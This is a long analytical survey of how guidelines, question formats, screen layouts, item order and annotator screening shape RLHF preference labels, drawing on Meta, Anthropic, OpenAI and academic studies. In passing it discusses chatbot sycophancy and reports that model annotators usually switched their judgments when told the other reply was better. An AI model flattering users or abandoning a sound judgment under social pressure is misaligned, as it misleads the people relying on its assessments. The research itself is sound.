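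Meta also separated the qualities and used a formula to settle conflicts between them. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, each with its own data and reward model. The safety guidelines listed "unqualified advice", including medical advice, among the main risks. Training used the safety model's score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the reply's safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The frank reply would therefore score higher unless its prompt was tagged or its safety score fell below that threshold.

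That threshold decided a trade-off between values, and no annotator saw it. Meta made a related choice when it excluded pairs from the safety data if the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, on the grounds that people would prefer safer replies. If some annotators did prefer a reply that the guidelines classed as unsafe, the reward model was not trained on that preference.

When labels for each quality are collected separately, as Coyne recommends, the developer decides how to weigh the qualities against each other. In the Anthropic and Meta projects, the developers did this after the labels had been collected. Reading such a project's guidelines is therefore not enough to learn its values.

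### Project Lily

Outsiders depend largely on leaks to learn what instructions are in use in 2026. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rate replies to real ChatGPT conversations. Contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user is asking for, and then rate and critique a set of replies. According to one guide, an excellent reply should show an understanding of the user's intent, be helpful and accurate, and be written in a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style.

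The word "appropriately" leaves the most to the contractor's judgment. The internal documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them) and not to present itself as human. Most people could tell warmth from flattery in extreme cases, but if a user has written a mediocre poem for her mother's funeral, contractors could disagree about whether a response is appropriately warm or sycophantic. Cox describes several guides but quotes little of them, so they may contain worked examples that show how to decide such cases. Without such examples, the quoted standard resembles the one-sentence definition that helped Röttger's control group so little.

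The written summary could do more to control interpretation than any adjective. Two contractors may disagree about the ibuprofen replies because one thinks the user wants permission and the other thinks she wants pain relief. They may also agree on what she wants but weigh the risk differently. A preference label alone does not distinguish these cases. OpenAI could compare the summaries to tell a misread prompt from a conflict of values, but Cox does not report whether it does.

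Contractors must also escalate tasks with potential safety concerns or personal information. Some of the hardest conflicts between helpfulness and harm may therefore leave the ordinary rating process and be decided by someone else under other instructions.

Written instructions also have no effect when annotators ignore them. An AI trainer who had worked for several companies told Cox about choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst. If one annotator in ten chose at random, a 90/10 split would become 86/14 and the score difference would fall from 2.2 to 1.8. If that annotator always picked the reply that the others rejected, the difference would fall to about 1.5. Reviewers check the work of OpenAI's contractors, but the review instructions that Cox quotes concern the use of AI, so someone who clicks at random without using AI might pass.

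### Discretion when principles conflict

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) applies the legal concept of discretion to annotators' decisions in cases like these. A judge has discretion when the rules conflict or fail to decide a case but the judge must still rule. Annotators have discretion in the same circumstances but face far less scrutiny, because they choose a reply without the published reasons and appeals that usually accompany a judge's decision.

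To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of replies under one principle at a time, then compared the results with the labels in existing safety datasets. On some pairs, every principle that favours either reply favours the same one. An annotator who chooses the other reply departs from all the stated principles, and how often this happens measures how arbitrary the labels are. On other pairs, the principles conflict, and the annotator's choice shows which one she put first. If annotators side with harmlessness in 64 of 100 conflicts with helpfulness, they have given it a priority that the guidelines didn't specify.

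The measure is only as good as the language model's interpretation of each principle. A departure from the apparent consensus could mean that the annotator was careless, that the annotator cared about something missing from the list, or that the model misinterpreted the principle. Still, the approach infers the ranking of principles from the labels, since it can't be determined from the guidelines. Buyl and colleagues also found that models trained on such datasets develop their own ranking of the principles, which may differ from the annotators', so correcting the guidelines may not fully correct the model.

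Rules are hard to rank in advance, partly because there are so many pairs to compare (253 for Sparrow's 23 rules). Most of those pairs never conflict, because most of the rules are prohibitions and a chatbot can obey any number of prohibitions by saying nothing. But if the guidelines also require the chatbot to help, they need to specify how much helpfulness to give up for each prohibition.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record with each label which guidelines they applied. Its review of earlier methods found only one that did this, a 2023 project on detecting antisemitism. Other projects keep no record of which guideline led to which label. If the annotator had noted that she relied on the rule about high-stakes domains for the ibuprofen question, the developer would know why the cautious reply won. Annotators can misreport their reasons, and recording them takes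 time, but the developer would at least have a record to audit.

### How examples narrow what annotators produce

Adding examples is an obvious way to reduce annotators' discretion. Annotators often find a worked example clearer than a definition, but they may also copy features of it that nobody meant to prescribe.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of test questions that crowd workers had written for language models. The example questions in the workers' instructions often followed patterns, such as a particular opening phrase, and the workers reproduced those patterns far too often. Models trained on the data did worse on questions that broke the patterns, so tests made up mostly of questions that followed them overstated the models' ability.

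These workers were writing questions, so the result applies most directly to the parts of a preference project in which annotators write. Anthropic's and Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, and InstructGPT's contractors wrote example answers. If every medical example in the guidelines concerns drug doses, annotators may write mostly about doses, and the dataset will contain little about grief, pregnancy or a frightening test result.

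The examples in guidelines might also narrow annotators' judgements. If guidelines illustrate a good medical reply with one that ends by advising the user to see a doctor, annotators could take that advice for a requirement and mark down good replies that lack it. Parmar and colleagues did not test this, but a team could by giving two groups of annotators the same rule with different examples.

### When a language model applies the text

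Written guidelines influence the labels even more in AI feedback, because the annotator is a language model that reads them afresh for every item. *Constitutional AI* established the method that later work followed. For each pair of replies, the researchers drew one of 16 written principles at random and asked a model which reply fitted it better. They used the model's probabilities for the two options as the label, so a pair could be labelled 70/30 without a vote among annotators.

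When the annotator is a model, a researcher can change the guidelines while keeping the annotator the same, which is nearly impossible with people. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained one model on principles written by Anthropic and another on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. Only about half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. It also tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model refused. Changing the guidelines can therefore alter a model's behaviour while barely changing its scores on general measures of quality.

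Vague guidelines work better with a model annotator than Röttger's control group might suggest. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduced the list of principles to one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Their largest models became harmless assistants with this principle alone, though longer lists gave better control over particular harms. Twenty people would probably disagree a great deal about how to apply the principle, but one model can apply it consistently because its earlier training has already supplied an interpretation. Many of the values in the labels then come from the model annotator and can't be found in the principle itself.

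The wording of principles also matters, and the wording that best predicts what people like may not be the one a model learns best. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared principles by how well judgements based on them matched human preferences. Principles that described good behaviour matched better than ones that listed faults to avoid or named character traits. However, models trained on such principles followed the prohibitions well and struggled with the positively worded principles.

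### What better instructions bought Skywork

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a rare comparison of the same human annotators working with and without written help. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on benchmarks that test how often a reward model picks the reply the benchmark counts as better. Annotators then checked further preference pairs under three set-ups, and the team trained on the results.

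| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The above, plus notes on each item and a guideline written for it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

A language model wrote the notes and the guideline for each item, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user would want, and how to decide between the replies. Under the full protocol, annotators also had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves.

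The item-by-item guidance added 0.7 points, but this result is fragile. Annotators labelled a different subset of pairs under each set-up, and reward models trained on the three subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The guideline also came with four other notes, so its own effect is unknown. The full protocol added another 2.1 points, well above the initial differences between subsets.

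Much of what the benchmarks test has a right answer. Some test whether the reward model can tell correct mathematics, code or factual claims from incorrect ones, and an annotator who can run the code will label such pairs more accurately. The large gain is therefore good evidence that tools reduce mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about the ibuprofen question, where an annotator can use a search engine to confirm that the two drugs are usually safe together but must still decide how much risk to accept for a user whose medical history is unknown. Where a benchmark does cover safety or taste, its answer key is based on somebody else's guidelines, and a higher score may only mean that Skywork's protocol happens to lead annotators to the same choices.

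The same study tested labels that language models produced without human help. Adding pairs filtered with these labels raised the score by only 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues at Skywork said might be random variation. Showing the models similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score 0.9 points above the result with unaided labels. The human examples evidently conveyed something that the written instructions had not, but it is unclear from the average score whether they conveyed a value or only helped the models spot mistakes.

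## How the form of the question can create the preference it records

Besides guidelines on what to judge, an annotation protocol includes choices about whether annotators score one reply or choose between two, what else is on the screen, and which items came before. These choices matter mainly because annotators may not already have a preference to report. Survey researchers have long doubted that people answer questions by reporting opinions they already hold. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found only weak correlations, which suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway.

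In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to annotators. They sort labels by what produced them and propose ways to distinguish the types.

### What can lie behind a label

In the earlier example, a user has written a mediocre poem for her mother's funeral. One reply praises the poem and the other suggests cutting two verses. An annotator picks the reply that praises it.

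She may have a *settled preference*. In that case, she believed before she saw the item that bereaved people need encouragement more than editing, and she would pick the praise again next week under any reasonable wording of the question.

She may have a *constructed preference*, formed when she is asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. If the previous item concerned tone, she is thinking about kindness and picks the praise, but after an item about accuracy she might pick the suggestions. She cares about both, and the protocol determines which one her choice reflects. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic documented an early example in 1971, when people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

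Her answer may be a *non-attitude*, meaning that she has no opinion but answers anyway. This is unlikely for the poem but easy to imagine for two nearly identical replies to "Hello", where she has to click something to reach the next item.

Or she may have a settled preference but interpret the question differently from other annotators. If she reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" and a colleague reads it as "informative", they will disagree about which feedback on the poem is more helpful, even if both think the praise is kinder and the suggestions more informative.

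| What lies behind the label | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Settled preference | Ask again later, in other words and with the replies in the opposite order | The same choice every time |
| Constructed preference | Ask the same thing in different words | The choice changes with the wording |
| Non-attitude | Repeat the identical item in a later session | The choice changes about as often as a coin toss would |
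| Different reading of "helpful" | Interview annotators, or replace the word with narrower questions | Annotators explain the word differently, or agree once the question is narrower |

Repeating a question cannot reveal that an annotator reads "helpful" differently from others, because someone who always takes the word to mean "supportive" will give the same answer each time. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend interviews and statistical checks for items that work differently in different groups of people. Repeating a question unchanged can also miss an annotator who has no opinion and always clicks the left-hand reply, since those answers look consistent until someone swaps the positions. A constructed preference may also survive the repeat if the same wording brings the same consideration to mind.

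The remedies also differ. A developer should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, and rewrite the guidelines where annotators interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some inconsistent choices are worth recording. If an annotator would choose reply A in 75 percent of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defend training on it. They object to training on choices that reflect no preference, or that depend on something the model should not learn, such as which reply came first.

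### The same annotator, asked twice

Most preference datasets contain no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find items with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of an annotator's score differences.

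By this standard, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7 percent) were inconsistent. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56.4 percent in PRISM and 36.7 percent in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from these medians that inconsistency is routine and not caused by a few careless annotators.

These rates are less reliable than they appear. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved identical replies, so in the others the annotator may have had good reason to change her score. A robustness check in the same paper gives a different PRISM rate, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs, and the paper does not reconcile the two. The larger pool may include different models' replies to the same prompt, and there is no reason to expect those to receive the same score.

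The PluriHarms rate is more clearly flawed, because it counts some correct ratings as inconsistencies. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt to be worse than the other in four of those pairs. By the definitions and counts in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" came from annotators who rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have.

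The clearest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave the same model's identical reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points and the largest was 90.

| How the researchers classified the case | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
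| Error in doing the task | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content. They decided that nobody could hold one about greetings and thanks, which helps explain why all 18 cases of this kind were classified as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, the figure of 25 out of 44 can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

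Some apparent non-attitudes may instead be sensible comparisons between replies. PRISM annotators scored several models' replies to a prompt together, so an annotator might give a plain greeting 100 beside a garbled reply and 50 beside a warmer one, even though the scale was meant to be absolute.

Constructed preferences matter more for a dataset's values than non-attitudes do, because a model will not learn much about ethics from meaningless scores for greetings. Only four of the 44 cases concerned value-laden content. The researchers classified three of them as constructed preferences, in which the annotator could defend either score, and none as non-attitudes.

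### Two wordings of one request

Three of the seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms can be used to test the effect of wording, because they make what the researchers considered the same request in different words. Across these pairs, annotators' two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. The rate was 5 percent for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22 percent for two about reverse-engineering an app, and 24 percent for two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one annotator rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

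These individual swings can cancel out or shift the average. They cancelled out for the app, where the two wordings averaged 48.2 and 49.3, so a large enough panel would have reached the same verdict on both. For the reactor, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding annotators would not remove that difference, because the wording moved the group as a whole.

The reactor prompts may not have been equivalent. The first was about ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, the second about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knows little about reactors could reasonably find the second less alarming. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent validation would strengthen the result.

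In the four pairs where one prompt was worse, 7.9 percent of ratings reversed the expected order by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, though a misread prompt or a slider set backwards could also produce them.

### Leaving out the inconsistent annotators

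Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts. For this result, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of her ratings within a theme by the variance expected if she had rated a random set of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict her rating, and a lower ratio means her ratings within a theme are similar.

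Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. For some prompts, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators. The researchers count 17 such prompts in the appendix, and 11 when the panels were drawn only from the less consistent half, but they do not explain how these counts produce the figure of 18.6 percent.

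Filtering out annotators with high ratios would look like routine quality control, but it would make this dataset stricter about harm and may not make it more accurate. Prompts within a theme are not equivalent. An annotator who separates requests for prevention advice from requests for methods will have a higher ratio on self-harm than one who rates everything about it as dangerous. The filter might therefore remove careful readers and keep people who judge by topic, which would also explain why the "consistent" annotators are harsher. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and personality barely predicted an annotator's ratio, so a developer could not use these traits to screen for it at recruitment.

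### Carelessness, noise and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not fully explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. This argument is convincing for the reactor prompts, where the whole group's ratings moved. It is weaker for greetings, because attention checks catch people who click through everything but can miss those who concentrate on hard items and move the slider carelessly on "Hello". Whether a rating reflects a lapse of attention or a non-attitude hardly matters for training, because neither contains a preference for the reward model to learn.

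Statisticians might object that better noise models, such as ones that give each annotator her own error rate, can handle the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that absent preferences and context-dependent ones need different treatment, which a single noise model cannot provide, and that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leaned towards permissiveness instead of scattering evenly. They are right that no model can distinguish an annotator who wavers from one who has no opinion when each pair has only one label. A good statistical model could estimate much of the difference from repeated and reworded items, so the dispute is largely about what data to collect.

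Repeating items need not cost much. In the paper's example, a project buys 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5 percent of the items adds 500 labels and $250. This would identify the least reliable annotators, although reworded items take more work to prepare than exact repeats.

Both datasets are also limited because they consist of scores, and the scores in PluriHarms are for prompts instead of replies. Most preference data consist of choices between two replies. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that making such a choice can be a more direct task than stating an abstract preference.

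### Scores against choices

If annotators had settled preferences, it should not matter whether they scored two replies separately or chose between them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same 500 pairs. They used the scores, given on a seven-point scale, to work out which reply each annotator preferred, and found that the two formats disagreed on about 60 percent of pairs. Three-quarters of these disagreements were milder cases, in which one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in 14 percent of all pairs.

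In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) made a tighter comparison by having the same people judge the same items in both formats at different times. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 items from Anthropic's public dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with two people judging each item. The annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5 for "quality", which the researchers deliberately left undefined, and separately chose the better reply or neither.

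Annotators agreed with each other about equally well in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no support for the common belief that comparisons give better data than scores.

The labels still differed. An annotator's scores implied the same preference as her direct choice only 60 percent of the time. In 12 percent of cases, she scored one reply higher but chose the other, which is close to the reversal rate in the earlier study. Only about a quarter of the items with severe disagreement in one format also had it in the other.

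Switching format would change many labels and alter which items looked contested, but a developer that checked only the agreement figures would conclude that the formats were interchangeable. It is uncertain how much of the mismatch in labels the format caused, because the annotators never repeated a task in the same format. If they would have contradicted themselves on, say, 30 percent of items in the same format, the change of format would account for only a small part of the mismatch.

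In a study of images, comparisons produced more agreement between experts than scores did. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Five experts covered each type of painting, scoring every picture from 1 to 5 and comparing 612 pairs on each quality. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking and measured how well the experts' rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means identical. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

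Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. The experts judged named qualities, while the students judged an undefined one. Each painting also appeared in about two dozen comparisons per expert, so one odd choice had little effect, whereas the students chose only once per pair. Clear criteria probably do not explain the whole contrast, because comparisons helped most on the more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

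Zhao and colleagues still needed the experts' scores because comparisons ranked the paintings but could not show whether the best was excellent or merely less bad than the others. They set the scale using paintings on which the experts' scores agreed. A reward model trained only on pairs likewise has no information about whether the preferred response is good or merely better than the alternative.

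The format of the question can also mislead a developer about which model is better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, with GPT-3.5 supplying the labels, and used each to select the best of 64 replies from a small chatbot. When people chose between replies, the model trained on choices improved the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the model trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people scored the replies one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the model trained on scores. A team that used choices for both training and testing would have seen a large advantage for the first model that did not appear when people scored the replies.

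### Defending a choice one did not make

Psychologists have also tested how firmly people hold a preference. In a 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers then secretly handed some of them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Most did not notice the swap. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for this failure, called choice blindness, in preference annotation.

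Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. The workers reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 workers reported none.

One worker preferred a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected reply, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the worker praised that reply as "specific and accurate".

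This does not mean that 91 percent of preference labels are arbitrary, because the workers had already chosen when the swap took place, and real annotation tools do not swap replies. The page showed only one reply, with nothing to compare it to, and some workers may have noticed the swap but assumed it was a glitch. Wu also found that 34.5 percent of the justifications matched the reply the worker had originally chosen, so many original choices still affected what workers wrote, even when nobody complained. Another 21 percent matched the rejected reply, and 35.5 percent were too vague to match either. Language models sorted the justifications, with some manual checks.

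The experiment weakens the case for treating written reasons as a record of why an annotator chose a reply. In about a fifth of the swaps, workers explained the merits of a reply they had just rejected. A project that asks annotators for reasons after each choice, or for the guideline behind it, may therefore collect some explanations invented on the spot. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose, which would prevent after-the-fact explanations but might also change the choice by drawing their attention to those criteria.

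Using language models instead of people as annotators brings different problems. Wu tested 15 models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, by calmly telling them that they had chosen the reply they had actually rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, and the highest acceptance rate for any model was 33 percent. But when Wu told them that the other reply was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched in 91 percent of cases.

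Wu also measured how much unreliable labels harm reward models by randomly reversing some labels in Anthropic's public dataset before training. With 10 percent reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by less than one percentage point, a drop few teams would notice. That model's average score gap between preferred and rejected replies halved when about 16 percent of labels were reversed, and a larger model's gap halved at about 33 percent.

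Reversing 30 percent of the labels did little harm when Wu chose the clearest pairs, but it nearly destroyed the signal when Wu chose the closest ones. Constructed preferences are also most likely in close pairs, and Bansal and colleagues found that scores and choices conflicted more often when replies were similar in quality.

Reversing half the labels left no information in the data about which reply was better, but the reward model still tended to score longer replies higher. Non-attitudes may have a similar effect.

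### The same definitions on different screens

The arrangement of buttons can change labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 annotators the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then randomly assigned them to five screen layouts. Three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets under every layout, and they could mark a tweet as hateful, offensive, both or neither.

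| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

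Annotators used both labels least when the two labels appeared on the same screen. Some may have ticked one box and moved on, and others may have treated the two categories as alternatives because they saw them side by side. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations, partly because the hate-speech button always came first. They suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

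They then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on the labels from each layout. Accuracy on a common test set varied only a little, from 77 to 80 percent for offensive language and from 68 to 70 percent for hate speech, but the models' predictions varied more. On offensive language, the four models trained on separate-screen labels agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another agreement coefficient) of 0.86 to 0.90. The model trained on single-screen labels agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. A developer comparing accuracy scores could easily have missed that the layout had changed what the model classified as offensive.

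Preference projects that ask about several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, must also decide whether to ask about them together or separately. If the result carries over, annotators who rate both on one screen might flag fewer replies as harmful than annotators who consider harm separately. Kern and colleagues studied single tweets, so this is a guess. They found that no layout was best, and they recommend using several within one project so that the data do not depend on the quirks of one.

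### Order, fatigue and strain

In the two layouts that took annotators through all their tweets twice, annotators used each label less often when they were asked about it on the second pass. They called 59.0 percent of tweets offensive when asked about offensiveness first and 54.4 percent when asked about it second. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but did not test for it. Annotators might also judge a tweet differently because they have already labelled it once.

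The evidence for order effects is firmer than the evidence for fatigue. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues) found that annotators' judgements changed with the order in which they saw items. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found in three datasets that the previous item influenced the next label. A poor item could raise or lower the following score. This can happen without fatigue, as early as the second item of the day. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator stops the effect from always falling on the same items, but if only one person judges each pair, the label still depends partly on what that person saw before.

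Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that prolonged distress could also change what annotators reward, leading them to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. In one illustration, strained annotators produce 20 percent of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply. An even split then becomes 53/47, a score difference of 0.12. With the penalty setting τ at 0.1, a model that was initially equally likely to produce either reply would produce the validating one about 3.3 times as often as the other.

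Those numbers are invented, and the paper contains no preference data. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators, who see large amounts of violent material, often with little support. Nobody has shown that similar strain is common among people who compare chatbot replies, or that it changes their choices. A direct test would need each annotator's labels in order and a record of the distressing material they had seen. The companies that hold such records have not published them.

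## How the choice of annotators changes the data

A developer can get different data by hiring different annotators, even if the guidelines, the question and the screen layout stay the same. The developer decides where to recruit, which applicants pass an entry test, which annotators keep getting work, and who labels which item. One of these decisions can undo the care taken over another. For example, a balanced group of recruits does not stay balanced if one part of it fails the entry test more often.

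### Where the annotators come from

OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered an anonymous survey. Of those respondents, about 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. Ouyang and colleagues say the contractors do not represent everyone who will use the model. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 and the work that followed.

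Most of Anthropic's data in 2022 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says that the team invited only US workers who held MTurk's "Masters" qualification. Spot checks had suggested that data from the general and international workforce were considerably worse, although the team did not study this systematically. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) advises against the Masters filter, calling it outdated and noting that it excludes people who joined MTurk later. A developer that uses the filter to improve quality therefore also selects for long-standing MTurk workers.

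Pay and working hours also affect who is available to annotate. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour, two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The respondents may not be typical, but a workforce under these conditions probably includes few people who can easily find steadier work.

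### How OpenAI tested applicants

OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT's annotation work in four ways. Applicants flagged sensitive passages, meaning any that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political or judgemental content, and ranked replies to customers' prompts. The researchers compared both the flags and the rankings with their own. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive content in many areas, but it could not legally hire by demographic group, so it relied on applicants' own assessments of what they could identify.

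The researchers aimed for at least 75 percent agreement on both flags and rankings, and an average writing grade of 6. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice of annotators was subjective.

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them, to see whether people who had not helped train InstructGPT would like its outputs. They did, about as much as the tested contractors did. The untested contractors agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time and the tested ones 72.6 percent, so by this measure the test did not produce a more uniform team. But this comparison is a weak check on the test, which was designed around sensitive content. Only about 7 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model were labelled sensitive, so even a large effect on those would barely change an average over all prompts.

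Other projects screened annotators more strictly. For *Llama 2* (2023), applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80 percent of the answers in a 42-question test that included sensitive topics. In a separate test, they had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), researchers required more than 85 percent agreement with in-house annotators on ten examples, read applicants' written reasons, and hired 29 of 1,000 people.

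### What a pass mark does to a mixed pool

Suppose half the applicants agree with the researchers on 85 percent of sensitive items and the other half on 65 percent. A test has 20 items and a pass mark of 15, which is OpenAI's 75 percent. If each item is an independent trial, the binomial formula gives the chance of passing:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}$$

Applicants with p = 0.85 pass about 93 percent of the time, and those with p = 0.65 pass about 25 percent of the time. If the applicant pool is split evenly between the two groups, the workforce is therefore split 79 to 21. Longer or repeated tests make the split more uneven.

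| Entry test | Pass rate of the 85% group | Pass rate of the 65% group | Make-up of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, pass mark 15 | 93% | 25% | 79 to 21 |
| 40 items, pass mark 30 | 97% | 12% | 89 to 11 |
| Two separate 20-item tests, pass mark 15 on each | 87% | 6% | 94 to 6 |

The shift carries over to the training data. If 80 percent of the first group but only 30 percent of the second prefer a refusal to the joke about the greedy priest, then without a test the refusal wins 55 to 45 and scores 0.2 higher than the joke. With the 20-item test, it wins about 70 to 30 and scores 0.8 higher. A low τ would widen that gap much further in the trained model. Although no annotator has changed her mind, average agreement with the researchers also rises from 75 to 81 percent.

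Researchers can produce the same effect without using their own opinions as the standard. A qualifying round for *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) required, among other things, that a worker not significantly disagree with the others on the same item more than 20 percent of the time. Even a careful worker can fail that condition if she consistently holds a minority view.

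### Careless annotators and dissenting ones

Whether the screened workforce is better depends on why the second group scored 65 percent. If they clicked carelessly, the test removed noise, but if they hold different views about jokes or swearing, it removed those views. The pattern of their answers can distinguish these cases, although the total score cannot. Careless applicants should miss items scattered through the test, while applicants who share a dissenting view should miss the same items.

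Another approach, proposed by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *How Humans Help LLMs*, is to check whether annotators are consistent with themselves. They argue that checking annotators against experts works poorly for preferences, because two careful people can legitimately disagree. They also argue that a developer can't judge an annotator by the finished model, because its performance depends on everyone's labels. They use a simple model of carelessness, in which an annotator who pays attention gives a real judgement and one who doesn't picks at random.

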